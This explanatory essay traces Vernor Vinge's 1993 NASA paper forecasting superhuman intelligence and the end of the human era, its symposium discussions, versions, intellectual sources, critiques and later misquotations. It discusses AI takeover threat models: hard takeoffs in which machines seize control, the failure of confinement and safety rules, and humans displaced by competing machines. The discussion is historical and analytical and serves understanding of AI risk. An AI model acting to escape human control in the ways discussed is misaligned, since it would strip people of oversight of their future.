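# Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that "the human era will be ended"

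## What did Vinge write in 1993, and where did it appear?

Vernor Vinge made his prediction in March 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he wrote for a NASA symposium in Ohio. The abstract begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence ..." These two sentences became one of the most quoted forecasts in writing about artificial intelligence.

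Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000. He also wrote science fiction, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award, the field's main prize.

In the rest of the abstract, Vinge asks whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events "so that we may survive". He says he will present some possible answers and some further dangers. The 1993 line is therefore the premise of a paper about survival, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. Vinge uses "Post-Human era" to mean whatever comes after the human era, and he treats physical extinction as one possibility.

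Vinge's "superhuman intelligence" could be a clever computer, a computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, a person joined so closely to a machine that the pair outthinks any human, or a human brain that biologists have improved.

Vinge is blunter in the abstract than in the body of the paper. In the body, he puts "I believe" before the thirty-year forecast and gives a range of years, 2005 to 2030. He also predicts there that greater-than-human intelligence will actually be created, while in the abstract he predicts only that we will have the means to create it. Read strictly, the abstract's first sentence could come true even if nobody used those means, although Vinge did not expect them to go unused.

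### The VISION-21 symposium

Vision-21 began as a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland who wanted a place to discuss technologies that did not exist yet. Marc Millis, a Lewis engineer, explained the group's reasoning in the symposium proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). He argued that work on any technology brings smaller gains as the technology nears its physical limits, and that an institution that has mastered it is badly placed to find its replacement. The group held its first symposium, on space travel, in 1990. Its second, on 30 and 31 March 1993, covered computers, robots and virtual reality.

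The event's stated aim was to stimulate thinking about the science that space exploration would need "over the next thousand years", a phrase that also appears in NASA's catalogue record, *Vision 21* (1993). The record places the event at Lewis, but the organizers' foreword, presumably the more reliable source, places it at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio.

The organizers invited four speakers who had each done notable work in two fields. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote fiction. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had also proposed using long tethers for transport in orbit. Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center studied Mars and worked on remotely operated robots, and Myron Krueger of the Artificial Reality Corporation worked on virtual reality as both an art and a science. Other participants contributed papers on rocket-engine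 simulation, electric propulsion, and a plan to survey and eventually colonize the Milky Way. The attendee list includes more than seventy people, most of them from Lewis or its contractors.

NASA asked Vinge, a science-fiction writer, to speculate and then published what he wrote, but this did not make the prediction NASA's own. The conference publication credits talks, posters and workshop notes to the people responsible for them, and Vinge's paper carries the address of his university department. The organizers wrote that NASA's main focus was always on near-term hardware and that they had called this meeting for people interested in "speculative far-term concepts".

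### What the participants made of it

Vinge led a discussion session on 30 March. According to notes by Tim Sarver-Verhey of Lewis, the end of the human era hardly came up. Rob Fisher, a sculptor and engineer at Carnegie Mellon, talked with Vinge about powerful computers for artists and described designing his sculptures with three-dimensional modeling software. Then Sarver-Verhey and another Lewis employee, Peter Michaels, started a conversation about the Internet. People worried that universities, government and industry were coming to depend on networks that the general public barely used. Vinge and Michaels answered that public access was growing, and gave the Cleveland Freenet, a local network, as an example.

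Vinge's paper devotes a long section to intelligence amplification (IA), his term for reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people with computers and networks instead of building a separate AI. His list of promising projects includes both art software and the Internet. Fisher offered his own work as an example of IA.

The next day, Moravec led a session titled "Pigs in Cyberspace". Millis's notes on the session start from the premise that machines will become more intelligent than their makers, with a predicted date of 2030 to 2050. They mention that Vinge had called this point a "Technological Singularity" the day before. Millis then wrote down what he called the big question, which was whether humanity would survive or people would become pets or livestock.

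Moravec assumed that the machines would stay competitive, because companies would have designed them to win in a market. They would spread through space, run into each other and merge, and they might offer people a simulated world to live in, in exchange for using the Earth as raw material. People in such a world could keep up only by shedding their simulated bodies and senses, and Moravec concluded that what was left would no longer be human. The audience attacked his assumptions, asking why a practically immortal being beyond human comprehension should keep an instinct for survival of the fittest. Some suggested that a large collective of machines could bog down like a bureaucracy. Others thought the machines might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and turn out harmless.

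All four invited speakers also sat on a panel, where they took questions from Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman. He asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people and were made in factories. "Competing against each other," said Moravec. Vinge remarked that Moravec had not said "competing against us", and Moravec agreed that humans would be "out of the game". He imagined companies automating everything from the sales force to the president and paying taxes to support the rest of us, who would, as he put it, be retired.

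Krueger did not see why the machines should compete. Computers have no drive to reproduce, and he suspected they would cooperate and stagnate unless someone programmed them to compete. Moravec replied that the companies that expand the most end up dominant, whatever goes on inside their machines. Vinge said the first successful robots would probably be the ones whose creators had a motive for making them competitive. His answer is stronger because it depends only on the makers' motives, though it applies mainly to the first generation. He also allowed that the rivalry might not resemble competition among animals, because machines could share information and success much as bacteria swap genes.

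Landis also asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge thought the word "design" was too strong. He said that builders of the largest computer systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions and then picking the ones that worked, and that parents do not understand the children they make either. Krueger said "We would kill it" when someone in the audience asked what people would do on recognizing a higher intelligence.

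Stoker was the only speaker who asked whether people wanted a future in which, within fifty years, they built machines that would put them out of business. Krueger answered that momentum and competition were carrying people towards a place nobody wanted to go. He then played down the danger, saying that people had got over losing to oxen at strength and to calculators at arithmetic, and would get over this too. Moravec thought robots might give people back the leisure of hunter-gatherers. Stoker was not satisfied, and asked what anyone would do with infinite free time if machines were better at everything. Moravec replied that the machines would become "part of the landscape". Vinge stayed out of this exchange. When Landis closed by asking for one technological wish, Vinge asked for cheap launches to low Earth orbit.

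### Two versions of the text

Vinge published the paper twice in 1993. NASA printed the first version in its proceedings, Conference Publication 10129, and Vinge kept a copy on his university web page with a notice allowing anyone to reproduce it whole. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, was guest-editing an issue of the related magazine *Whole Earth Review* and asked Vinge for something on the singularity. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and he later sent Brand a revision. The contents list of Whole Earth Review (1993) places it on page 88 of the winter issue, under the shorter title "Technological Singularity".

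The line "the human era will be ended" appears only in the abstract of the NASA version. The magazine version seems to have had no abstract. Two transcriptions of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), one on a Carnegie Mellon website and another that keeps Brand's introduction, go straight from the copyright notice to the first section. Both are retyped texts rather than scans, so it is very likely, but not certain, that the magazine's subscribers never saw the line. They did see the thirty-year forecast, the range of years and the word "Posthuman".

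Most of the other changes are light editing, but several of them make the magazine version a little less alarming or less literary.

| Subject | NASA version | Whole Earth version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Abstract with the 1993 line | Section 1, "What Is The Singularity?" |
| Nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's view of superhuman minds | They will come soon and threaten the human status quo | They will come soon |
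| Laws against thinking machines | Would fail; mentions the ban in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* | Would fail; no mention of *Dune* |
| Safety rules built into a machine | Would fail, but Vinge lingers over the dream of "benevolent gods" | Would fail |
| The Internet | Fastest-moving project on the IA list, and may bring on the Singularity first | Fastest-moving project on the IA list |

### Where the idea came from

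In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, such as zero for 1/x. In physics, it is a place where the equations no longer give usable answers, such as the center of a black hole. Vinge was not the first to apply the word to history. He quotes a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague about the acceleration of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, the acceleration seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not the creation of a superhuman mind.

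Vinge took the idea of a superhuman mind from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but thought Good had not faced its worst consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not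 be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" as a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the science magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* page lists the column as the earliest known use of the word in this sense and reprints its key passage. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote, and human history would then pass into something as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. His main example was that novelists who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down and keep the world intelligible.

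That passage already contains the core of the 1993 paper, but "soon" has no date, and a future that people cannot understand is milder than one that is no longer theirs. In 1993 Vinge replaced "soon" with thirty years and predicted that the human era would be over by the end of that period. He also named competition as the driving force, because anyone who held back from automation would lose to someone who did not.

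Vinge defined the Singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and "our models must be discarded". He held that the first change causes the second, because people cannot foresee what a mind beyond theirs will do. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the Internet, he said he used the word because everything past that point is "completely unknowable".

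Other writers soon used the term "singularity" more loosely. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story in *Analog* in which Marc Stiegler credited Vinge with the idea but described a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, which is closer to von Neumann's idea. Vinge distinguished his idea from this one in 1993, writing that without superhuman minds, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

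Good's intelligence explosion, a loop in which machines design better machines, is one way to reach the Singularity. Vinge's definition would also fit a world in which people became superhuman minds by joining with their computers and networks, and nobody ever built an ultraintelligent machine.

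## Why did Vinge expect superhuman intelligence to end the human era?

Vinge argued in four steps:

1. People can reach superhuman intelligence by any of four routes: AI, networks, human-computer interfaces and biology.
2. AI, networks and interfaces all depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so at least one route should succeed within about thirty years.
3. A superhuman mind would speed up progress, including progress in making still better minds, and people would lose control of what followed.
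4. Each advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, so someone would take every step even if all the world's governments feared the result.

If all four hold, people will no longer be the most capable minds on Earth, which is mainly what Vinge meant by the end of the human era.

### Four routes and the hardware behind them

Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, three others would remain. He later told an AI conference that the range of projects was among the strongest arguments for the Singularity (Vinge, 2010). By then he had dropped biology from the list and added "Digital Gaia", a mass of tiny networked sensors and processors spread through the world. But the original four routes are not independent, and all of them could stall if hardware stopped improving. In notes he added to the 1993 paper ten years later, Vinge wrote that even the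 biological route depended indirectly on better computers.

Vinge based his assessment of computer hardware on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case those computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

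These estimates are closer together than they seem if hardware keeps improving. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, puts the doubling time of computing power at a year and a half. At that rate, computers would close a thousandfold gap in about 15 years and a gap of ten billion in about 50. Vinge worried that the improvement would stop. He thought that if the larger estimate was right, engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s.

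Matching the brain's raw power was also only a precondition. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had well surpassed the brain. His date therefore looks optimistic even by his own evidence, because it depended on both early parity and fairly quick software, and the majority at the workshop allowed for parity as late as 2032.

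Some critics denied that a machine could have a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose thought that neurons exploit quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot reproduce. According to Damien Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge answered that if the mechanism is physical, engineers can learn to use it too. The research might take extra decades, which would make Vinge's date wrong but would not affect the rest of the argument.

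### The runaway

Vinge argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests variations by whether creatures live or die. People can run such tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A similar jump would follow if machines ran these tests much faster than brains can. Vinge expected developments once thought to be a million years away to arrive within a century, and he thought the event that set them off might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

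The economist Robin Hanson organized the most thorough early examination of this argument. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology.

When commentators asked why the change should be so fast, Vinge mostly repeated the analogy. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and gave two counterexamples. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. Computers then became enormously faster, but progress hardly sped up. Hanson accepted that superhuman machines might transform the world over a billion years, but he saw no analysis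 supporting the claim that they would do so within a few years of appearing. His second counterexample is weaker than his first, because people still did most of the thinking while computers got faster, but he was right that the analogy doesn't establish how fast the change would be.

In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge gave another reason to expect rapid change: the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread rapidly across the Internet. The worm shows that software can spread quickly, but not that it can improve itself quickly.

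Self-improvement might also have diminishing returns. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within thirty or forty years but thought runaway self-improvement improbable. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 100, its first redesign adds 50, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. It could improve forever without reaching 200. Walsh also distinguished skill at a task from skill at improving oneself, noting that deep learning had become better at recognizing speech but no better at redesigning itself. This was a fair description of systems in 2016, but it doesn't show what later systems can do.

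The same arithmetic gives the opposite result if the time between improvements shrinks. Hutter repeats an older argument in which machines do the research and double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. A theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers both cases. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the intervals add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even huge gains are therefore not enough if the intervals shrink too slowly. The gains can be small and shrinking if the intervals shrink a little faster, as when the nth gain is 1/n and the nth interval is 1/n^1.01.

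Vinge told the 1998 commentators that he had never meant anything would become infinite. His argument requires only that machines far surpass people. If an ordinary person also scores 100 on Walsh's scale, a machine that stops improving just short of 200 may already be far enough ahead. The argument therefore depends on whether improvement stops near the human level or far above it.

Economists have since tried to work out when an intelligence explosion would stall. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each improvement takes more research effort than the last, and a runaway happens only if research capacity grows fast enough to outweigh this. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the obstacle is computing power. If extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of it, a growing number of AI researchers will end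 up waiting for machines to test their ideas on, and the explosion will stall. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind such a runaway lack support. Vinge offered no such condition in 1993. He wrote that there seemed to be no reason why progress would not produce still more intelligent minds, and this is the weakest part of his argument.

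### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could surpass ours. The first, which he called weak superhumanity, is to think as we do but much faster. At a million times human speed, a mind would do about 2,700 years of thinking in one day. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of our time.

It would also spend much of its life waiting, because at that speed a week-long laboratory experiment would seem to last about 19,000 years. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, objected that a fast thinker would still need experiments, money and the cooperation of slower people, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hutter argues more abstractly that speeding up a mind and its surroundings together changes nothing for the mind. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but gets fewer observations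 for each hour of its own thought, and this lack of information may limit how much it can do.

Strong superhumanity means a mind that is better than a human's in kind, not just in speed. Vinge could not say what such a mind would be like, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours, but presumably still without gaining human insight.

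Walsh argued against the Singularity by writing that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Vinge had already used the dog to make the same point about speed, but he added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. The two agree that speed is not enough, but disagree about whether either people or machines would find the right rewiring quickly. On this question More sided with Walsh, remarking that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet built anything smarter.

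Intelligence may also have an upper limit, but this would protect the human era only if the limit were just above human level. Hutter uses a formal measure that scores any agent between zero and one by how well it achieves goals across all possible environments. On this measure a perfect agent exists in theory, so intelligence cannot grow indefinitely. Hutter doubts that people are near this limit, though he cannot rule it out.

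### Why nobody would stop

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He also doubted that people could safely confine a superhuman mind or bind it with rules.

This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It is less convincing against an agreement among all countries, since Vinge assumed that competition would defeat any such agreement and did not discuss how governments might enforce one. Hutter, more carefully, called it very difficult, "but not impossible", to resist technology and market forces, and compared the problem to the slow talks on climate change. He thought the most likely thing to prevent a singularity was people not wanting one, though he did not think this very likely.

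Vinge also thought competition could make the change more dangerous. In his 2003 notes, he contrasted a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds gain control within a few hundred hours, with a soft takeoff lasting decades or more than a century. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two countries would run secret projects and spy on each other with ever better tools, until they were doing decades' worth of espionage in the last few hours and had given up all human judgment. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which would leave time to plan and experiment. Even in 1993 he thought people could influence the starting conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, but he admitted that they might not know which way to push.

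### Was there a safer route?

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so engineers could improve on it without first working out what a mind is. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers. He also considered direct links to the brain, and thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes.

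Vinge had hoped to find that IA was also clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". People carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. In 2010 he repeated that sudden amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that amplification could also come gradually.

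Another problem, according to Hutter, is that the computer half of an enhanced person can keep growing but the brain cannot, so the machine would do more and more of the thinking until the brain was superfluous. Vinge's 2010 talk includes a more hopeful picture, taken from the writer David Brin, in which computers supply processing power while the brain continues to supply desires and goals. Both could be true for a while, since the brain could keep setting goals long after the computer had taken over most of the thinking, but it is not obvious why the brain would keep that role forever.

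### What "ended" means

Vinge gave his plainest explanation in *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 *Wired* interview with Kevin Kelly. Once there are machines smarter than any human, he said, "That's the end of the human era". He said the closest analogy is the rise of humans among the animals, most of which survived our arrival but no longer decide what happens to the world.

Vinge considered extinction one possible end to the human era, but thought it might not be the scariest. He suggested that minds at the human level could still be useful as components, running devices or doing low-level work inside a much larger mind. Some might only process signals. Others might be quite like people, but so devoted to one task that they would be put in a mental hospital today. These minds might not be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

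Vinge then describes the best outcome he can think of, in which people become their own successors, live as long as the universe allows, and treat those who stay unaltered kindly, perhaps even letting them seem to be in charge. He thought this would end the human era too. A mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing, and would eventually have little in common with the person they once were.

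When Kelly pressed him on this, Vinge said that someone who had grown a million or a billion times larger would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote, and that this began to sound like death. Kelly said it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said it was still the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared a person to a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic Ocean. Kelly has a point, since people don't regret having grown from a zygote, and a person might welcome every stage of such growth. Vinge also wrote that knowledge, memory and thought could all survive, although minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves would no longer be separate selves in our sense.

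Vinge's prediction therefore rules out only a future in which people stay roughly as they are and remain the leading minds. The physicist Michael Nielsen challenged even this in 1998, suggesting that superhuman machines might want nothing that we want and might leave us alone, much as we leave bacteria alone. Vinge found this plausible and wondered whether such minds would prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck in our part of the universe. By 2010 he had come to think that superhuman minds might welcome ordinary people as a backup in case of disaster. In both cases humans would survive without being the leading minds.

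### How much can anyone predict?

Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable drew more criticism in the 1998 discussion than anything else he had said. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that some things are predictable. He expected a superhuman mind to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and thought economics could partly predict how competing minds would behave. He also thought the makers of a superhuman mind could shape its values, and through them the future, unless they made a serious mistake. He added that people would have no reason to try for a good outcome if nothing were knowable.

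Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that progress after the Singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, although his intuition still favored the stronger version. He described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well, a conscious decision-maker no deeper than a human but with extraordinarily good intuition, because a vast unconscious system did most of its thinking. In a soft takeoff, he wrote, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. The milder claim barely weakens his main argument, because people might foresee a good deal about the future and still not be running it.

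### What failure would look like

In 1993 Vinge imagined that a world without a Singularity would have very powerful hardware, but none of it would ever wake up. People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, that engineers might never learn to organize powerful hardware into a superhuman mind.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge had already half-jokingly named this idea "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, so a millionfold improvement in hardware would bring just six times the gain of a tenfold one. Vinge admitted that the rule was a bungle as stated, since he had no measure of how effective software is. But he took the possibility seriously, and on the mailing list that September he ranked a failure to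 manage complexity as the second most likely future, behind a very hard takeoff.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) listed signs that the Singularity was not coming. Large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Buyers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, and Moore's law would fail without reaching any physical limit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering their retirement homes, asking where the Singularity was. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

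In 1998 he had described the opposite signs, including lasting unemployment caused by technology and an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers at leading research groups. He put most weight on how people built their largest systems. If they kept writing software by deterministic methods, he would bet on failure. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by unpredictable methods closer to biology, the Singularity was probably on its way. In that case, within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals.

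## How did the line become a standard quotation?

The 1993 line spread mainly because it opens a paper that anyone may copy. Writers were quoting it by 1998, although some of the people who did most to spread the idea had found it in Vinge's fiction or his earlier essays. Since then, writers have used the line as an epigraph, quoted it to credit Vinge with the idea, and judged it as a forecast. A well-known book about extinction has nearly the same words in its subtitle.

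### A paper anyone could copy

The notice on Vinge's own web copy permits "verbatim copying/translation and distribution" of the entire article, provided the notice is kept. A stricter notice, on a copy at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, permits only noncommercial copying. Both require the whole text, so anyone who copied the NASA version and followed the rules also copied the abstract at the top, which contains the line. The Bangkok copy opens with this abstract, as do a copy that a blogger posted in February 2009 and one on The Decoder, an AI news site. Vinge wrote in his bibliography that people had told him of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi, whose addresses belong to a web-hosting site and a discount-code site.

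Readers of the magazine version and of some later reprints probably never saw the line. *The Transhumanist Reader*, a 2013 anthology, prints Vinge's paper under the magazine's title and starts at the first section.

A website that collects the writings of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the singularity, also carries Vinge's paper, under the title *What is the Singularity?*. A biographical note there quotes the words "the human era will be ended", but describes Vinge as predicting "superhuman artificial intelligence". He wrote "superhuman intelligence", which could equally be a person enhanced by computers or biology. The note mentions a novel that Vinge published in 2006, so it was written at least thirteen years after the paper. Google Play's *Vernor Vinge* has almost the same sentence, including the added word "artificial".

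### From 1998 to 2011

Damien Broderick, who wrote *The Spike*, opened his contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion with the line. Vinge replied that the quotation did show the focus of his idea, which he then reduced to two points: superhuman intelligence seemed plausible after a few more years of technical progress, and progress after that would be harder to understand. He left out the two details that make the line memorable, the thirty years and the end of the human era. Broderick didn't rely on Vinge's date either. In his 1997 book, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he expected the upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030".

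Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, came to the subject through a different sentence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), an email he sent during the same debate, he recalled borrowing Vinge's collection *True Names* from a library and reading on page 47 that history would reach "a kind of singularity" and that the world would then pass beyond our understanding. That sentence gives no date and is about the limits of understanding rather than who runs the world. Yudkowsky wrote that he first thought Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

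Vinge had sent Stewart Brand the magazine version, but Brand used Vinge's novels to explain the idea in *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. Brand retells the mystery in *Across Realtime*, whose characters return from a long isolation to find that everyone else on Earth has disappeared. They work out that inventions had been arriving within months of each other, then within days, until the record stopped. Brand called the prospect frightening and assumed that people would "somehow dodge it or finesse it". He doesn't quote the line, though it would have suited the chapter well, which is consistent with the magazine never having printed it.

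In 2008, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, credited Vinge's paper with launching the modern singularity movement. The editors gave him the last word in the issue.

The prediction reached a mass audience in a more cheerful version, Time's February 2011 cover story "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Both the year and the emphasis on immortality came from Kurzweil. According to The Next Web (2011), the Time article introduced Vinge and Good among the early figures but did not explore the pessimistic view.

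### What writers use it for

Hutter used the line as the epigraph to his introduction in 2012, without comment. It indicates the subject but is not part of his argument. It also fits the paper a little awkwardly, because Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change in finite time, which Vinge had said he did not mean.

Walsh used the line in 2016 to give credit for the idea of the technological singularity. He wrote that many people attribute the idea to Vinge, and he quoted the line as Vinge's prediction after mentioning Ulam's recollection of von Neumann and Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He then defined the singularity as the point when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. This definition is much closer to Good's idea than to Vinge's line, which does not mention self-improvement. Walsh disputed only the date in the line's first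 sentence.

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat called his 2013 book *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. Vinge had used the phrase "the end of the human era" in a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved by Elon University, though Barrat may not have taken it from him. The main title recalls Good's remark about the last invention people need to make, and the extract in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* is headed "The Intelligence Explosion", a phrase of Good's.

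According to Barrat's page at Macmillan Speakers, the dangers he describes include an AI arms race and the annihilation of humanity by superintelligent machines. For Vinge, extinction was only one way the human era could end. A reader who comes to the 1993 line from Barrat's book could easily take it as a prediction that everyone will die.

Scientific American's review of Barrat's *Our Final Invention* accepted the book's warning and rated a major AI event as much more probable than a major asteroid impact. But the reviewer complained that Barrat gave only about half a chapter to what anyone could do about it. The same complaint applies to quoting Vinge's 1993 line alone, because that leaves out the question he asked next, about what people could do.

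Other people treat the line as a forecast with a deadline. *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in the anonymous archive of AI predictions Boys Who Cried AI, marks the prediction "Closed" and gives its predicted arrival as 2023. The stated reason is that thirty years passed without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era. But Vinge gave thirty years only for the means to create superhuman intelligence. He put the end of the era "shortly after", and allowed until 2030 in the body of the paper.

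### Misquotations and omissions

History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* calls the line "oft-quoted" but misquotes it, with "shortly thereafter" in place of "shortly after". That error is harmless, but two others on the page could mislead someone looking for the source. It gives the paper's title as "What is the Singularity?", which is the heading of the paper's first section, and it misdates Vinge's January 1983 *Omni* column to January 1993.

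Bariiev (2025), in *The Singularity Warfare*, makes the opposite mistake and dates the 1993 paper to 1983, although his footnote has the right year. The two pieces are easy to confuse because they cover the same subject and were published ten years apart, but the error moves the end of Vinge's thirty-year window from 2023 to 2013. Bariiev also writes that Vinge's Post-Human era turns Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into indispensable ethical rules, whereas Vinge thought that rules of this kind would fail.

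Some writers credit Vinge with the word "singularity". The blog Afflictor says that the 1993 essay "coined the word", but Vinge had used it in print ten years earlier and credits von Neumann in the essay. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea of runaway progress further back, to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. Adams later extended his law to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

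Accurate quotations also leave out context. Hutter, Walsh and Goodreads' *The coming technological singularity Quotes* all stop at "ended", before Vinge's next two questions, about avoiding such progress and surviving it, so the line sounds like a verdict. Omitting his range of 2005 to 2030 makes the forecast look more exact than it was. The quotations also omit the routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI, so someone who knows only the two sentences can't tell that Vinge would have counted a human-computer team.

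### Is it a religious prophecy?

The line predicts the end of an age and gives a date, and people noticed early that it resembled religious prophecy. Broderick regretted in 1998 that the timing came so close to "the dates proposed by the superstitious", and Vinge repeated the remark in his reply without disputing it. By 1999 Brand had heard enthusiasts speak of a "techno-rapture", due around 2035. The Rapture is the belief of some Christians that God will one day lift the faithful up to heaven. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* uses the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", although the believers in the novel turn out to be right.

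IEEE Spectrum preferred the phrase "the rapture of the geeks". It argued that people have always longed to escape death, and that believers in uploading their minds to computers were predicting the technology just soon enough to save themselves. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is mainly an argument against Kurzweil, and the magazine acknowledged that some versions of the singularity don't involve everlasting life. Kurzweil's critics can point to a section of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) titled "The Singularity as Transcendence". Fisher and Severini also report that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

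Vinge, who was born in 1944, also chose convenient dates, which ran from his early sixties to his mid-eighties. Wishful thinking may help to explain why he expected superhuman intelligence so soon, though a forecaster's motives cannot show that a forecast is false. It is a poor explanation of his prediction that the human era would end, because the line contains no promise of salvation and Vinge doubted that anyone who lived forever would remain the same person.

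Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought any thinker who denied having a bias was self-deceiving. When another commentator suggested renaming the Singularity "the transcendence", Vinge liked the idea because nobody would then think something was going to become infinite, but he saw that the new name might sound religious.

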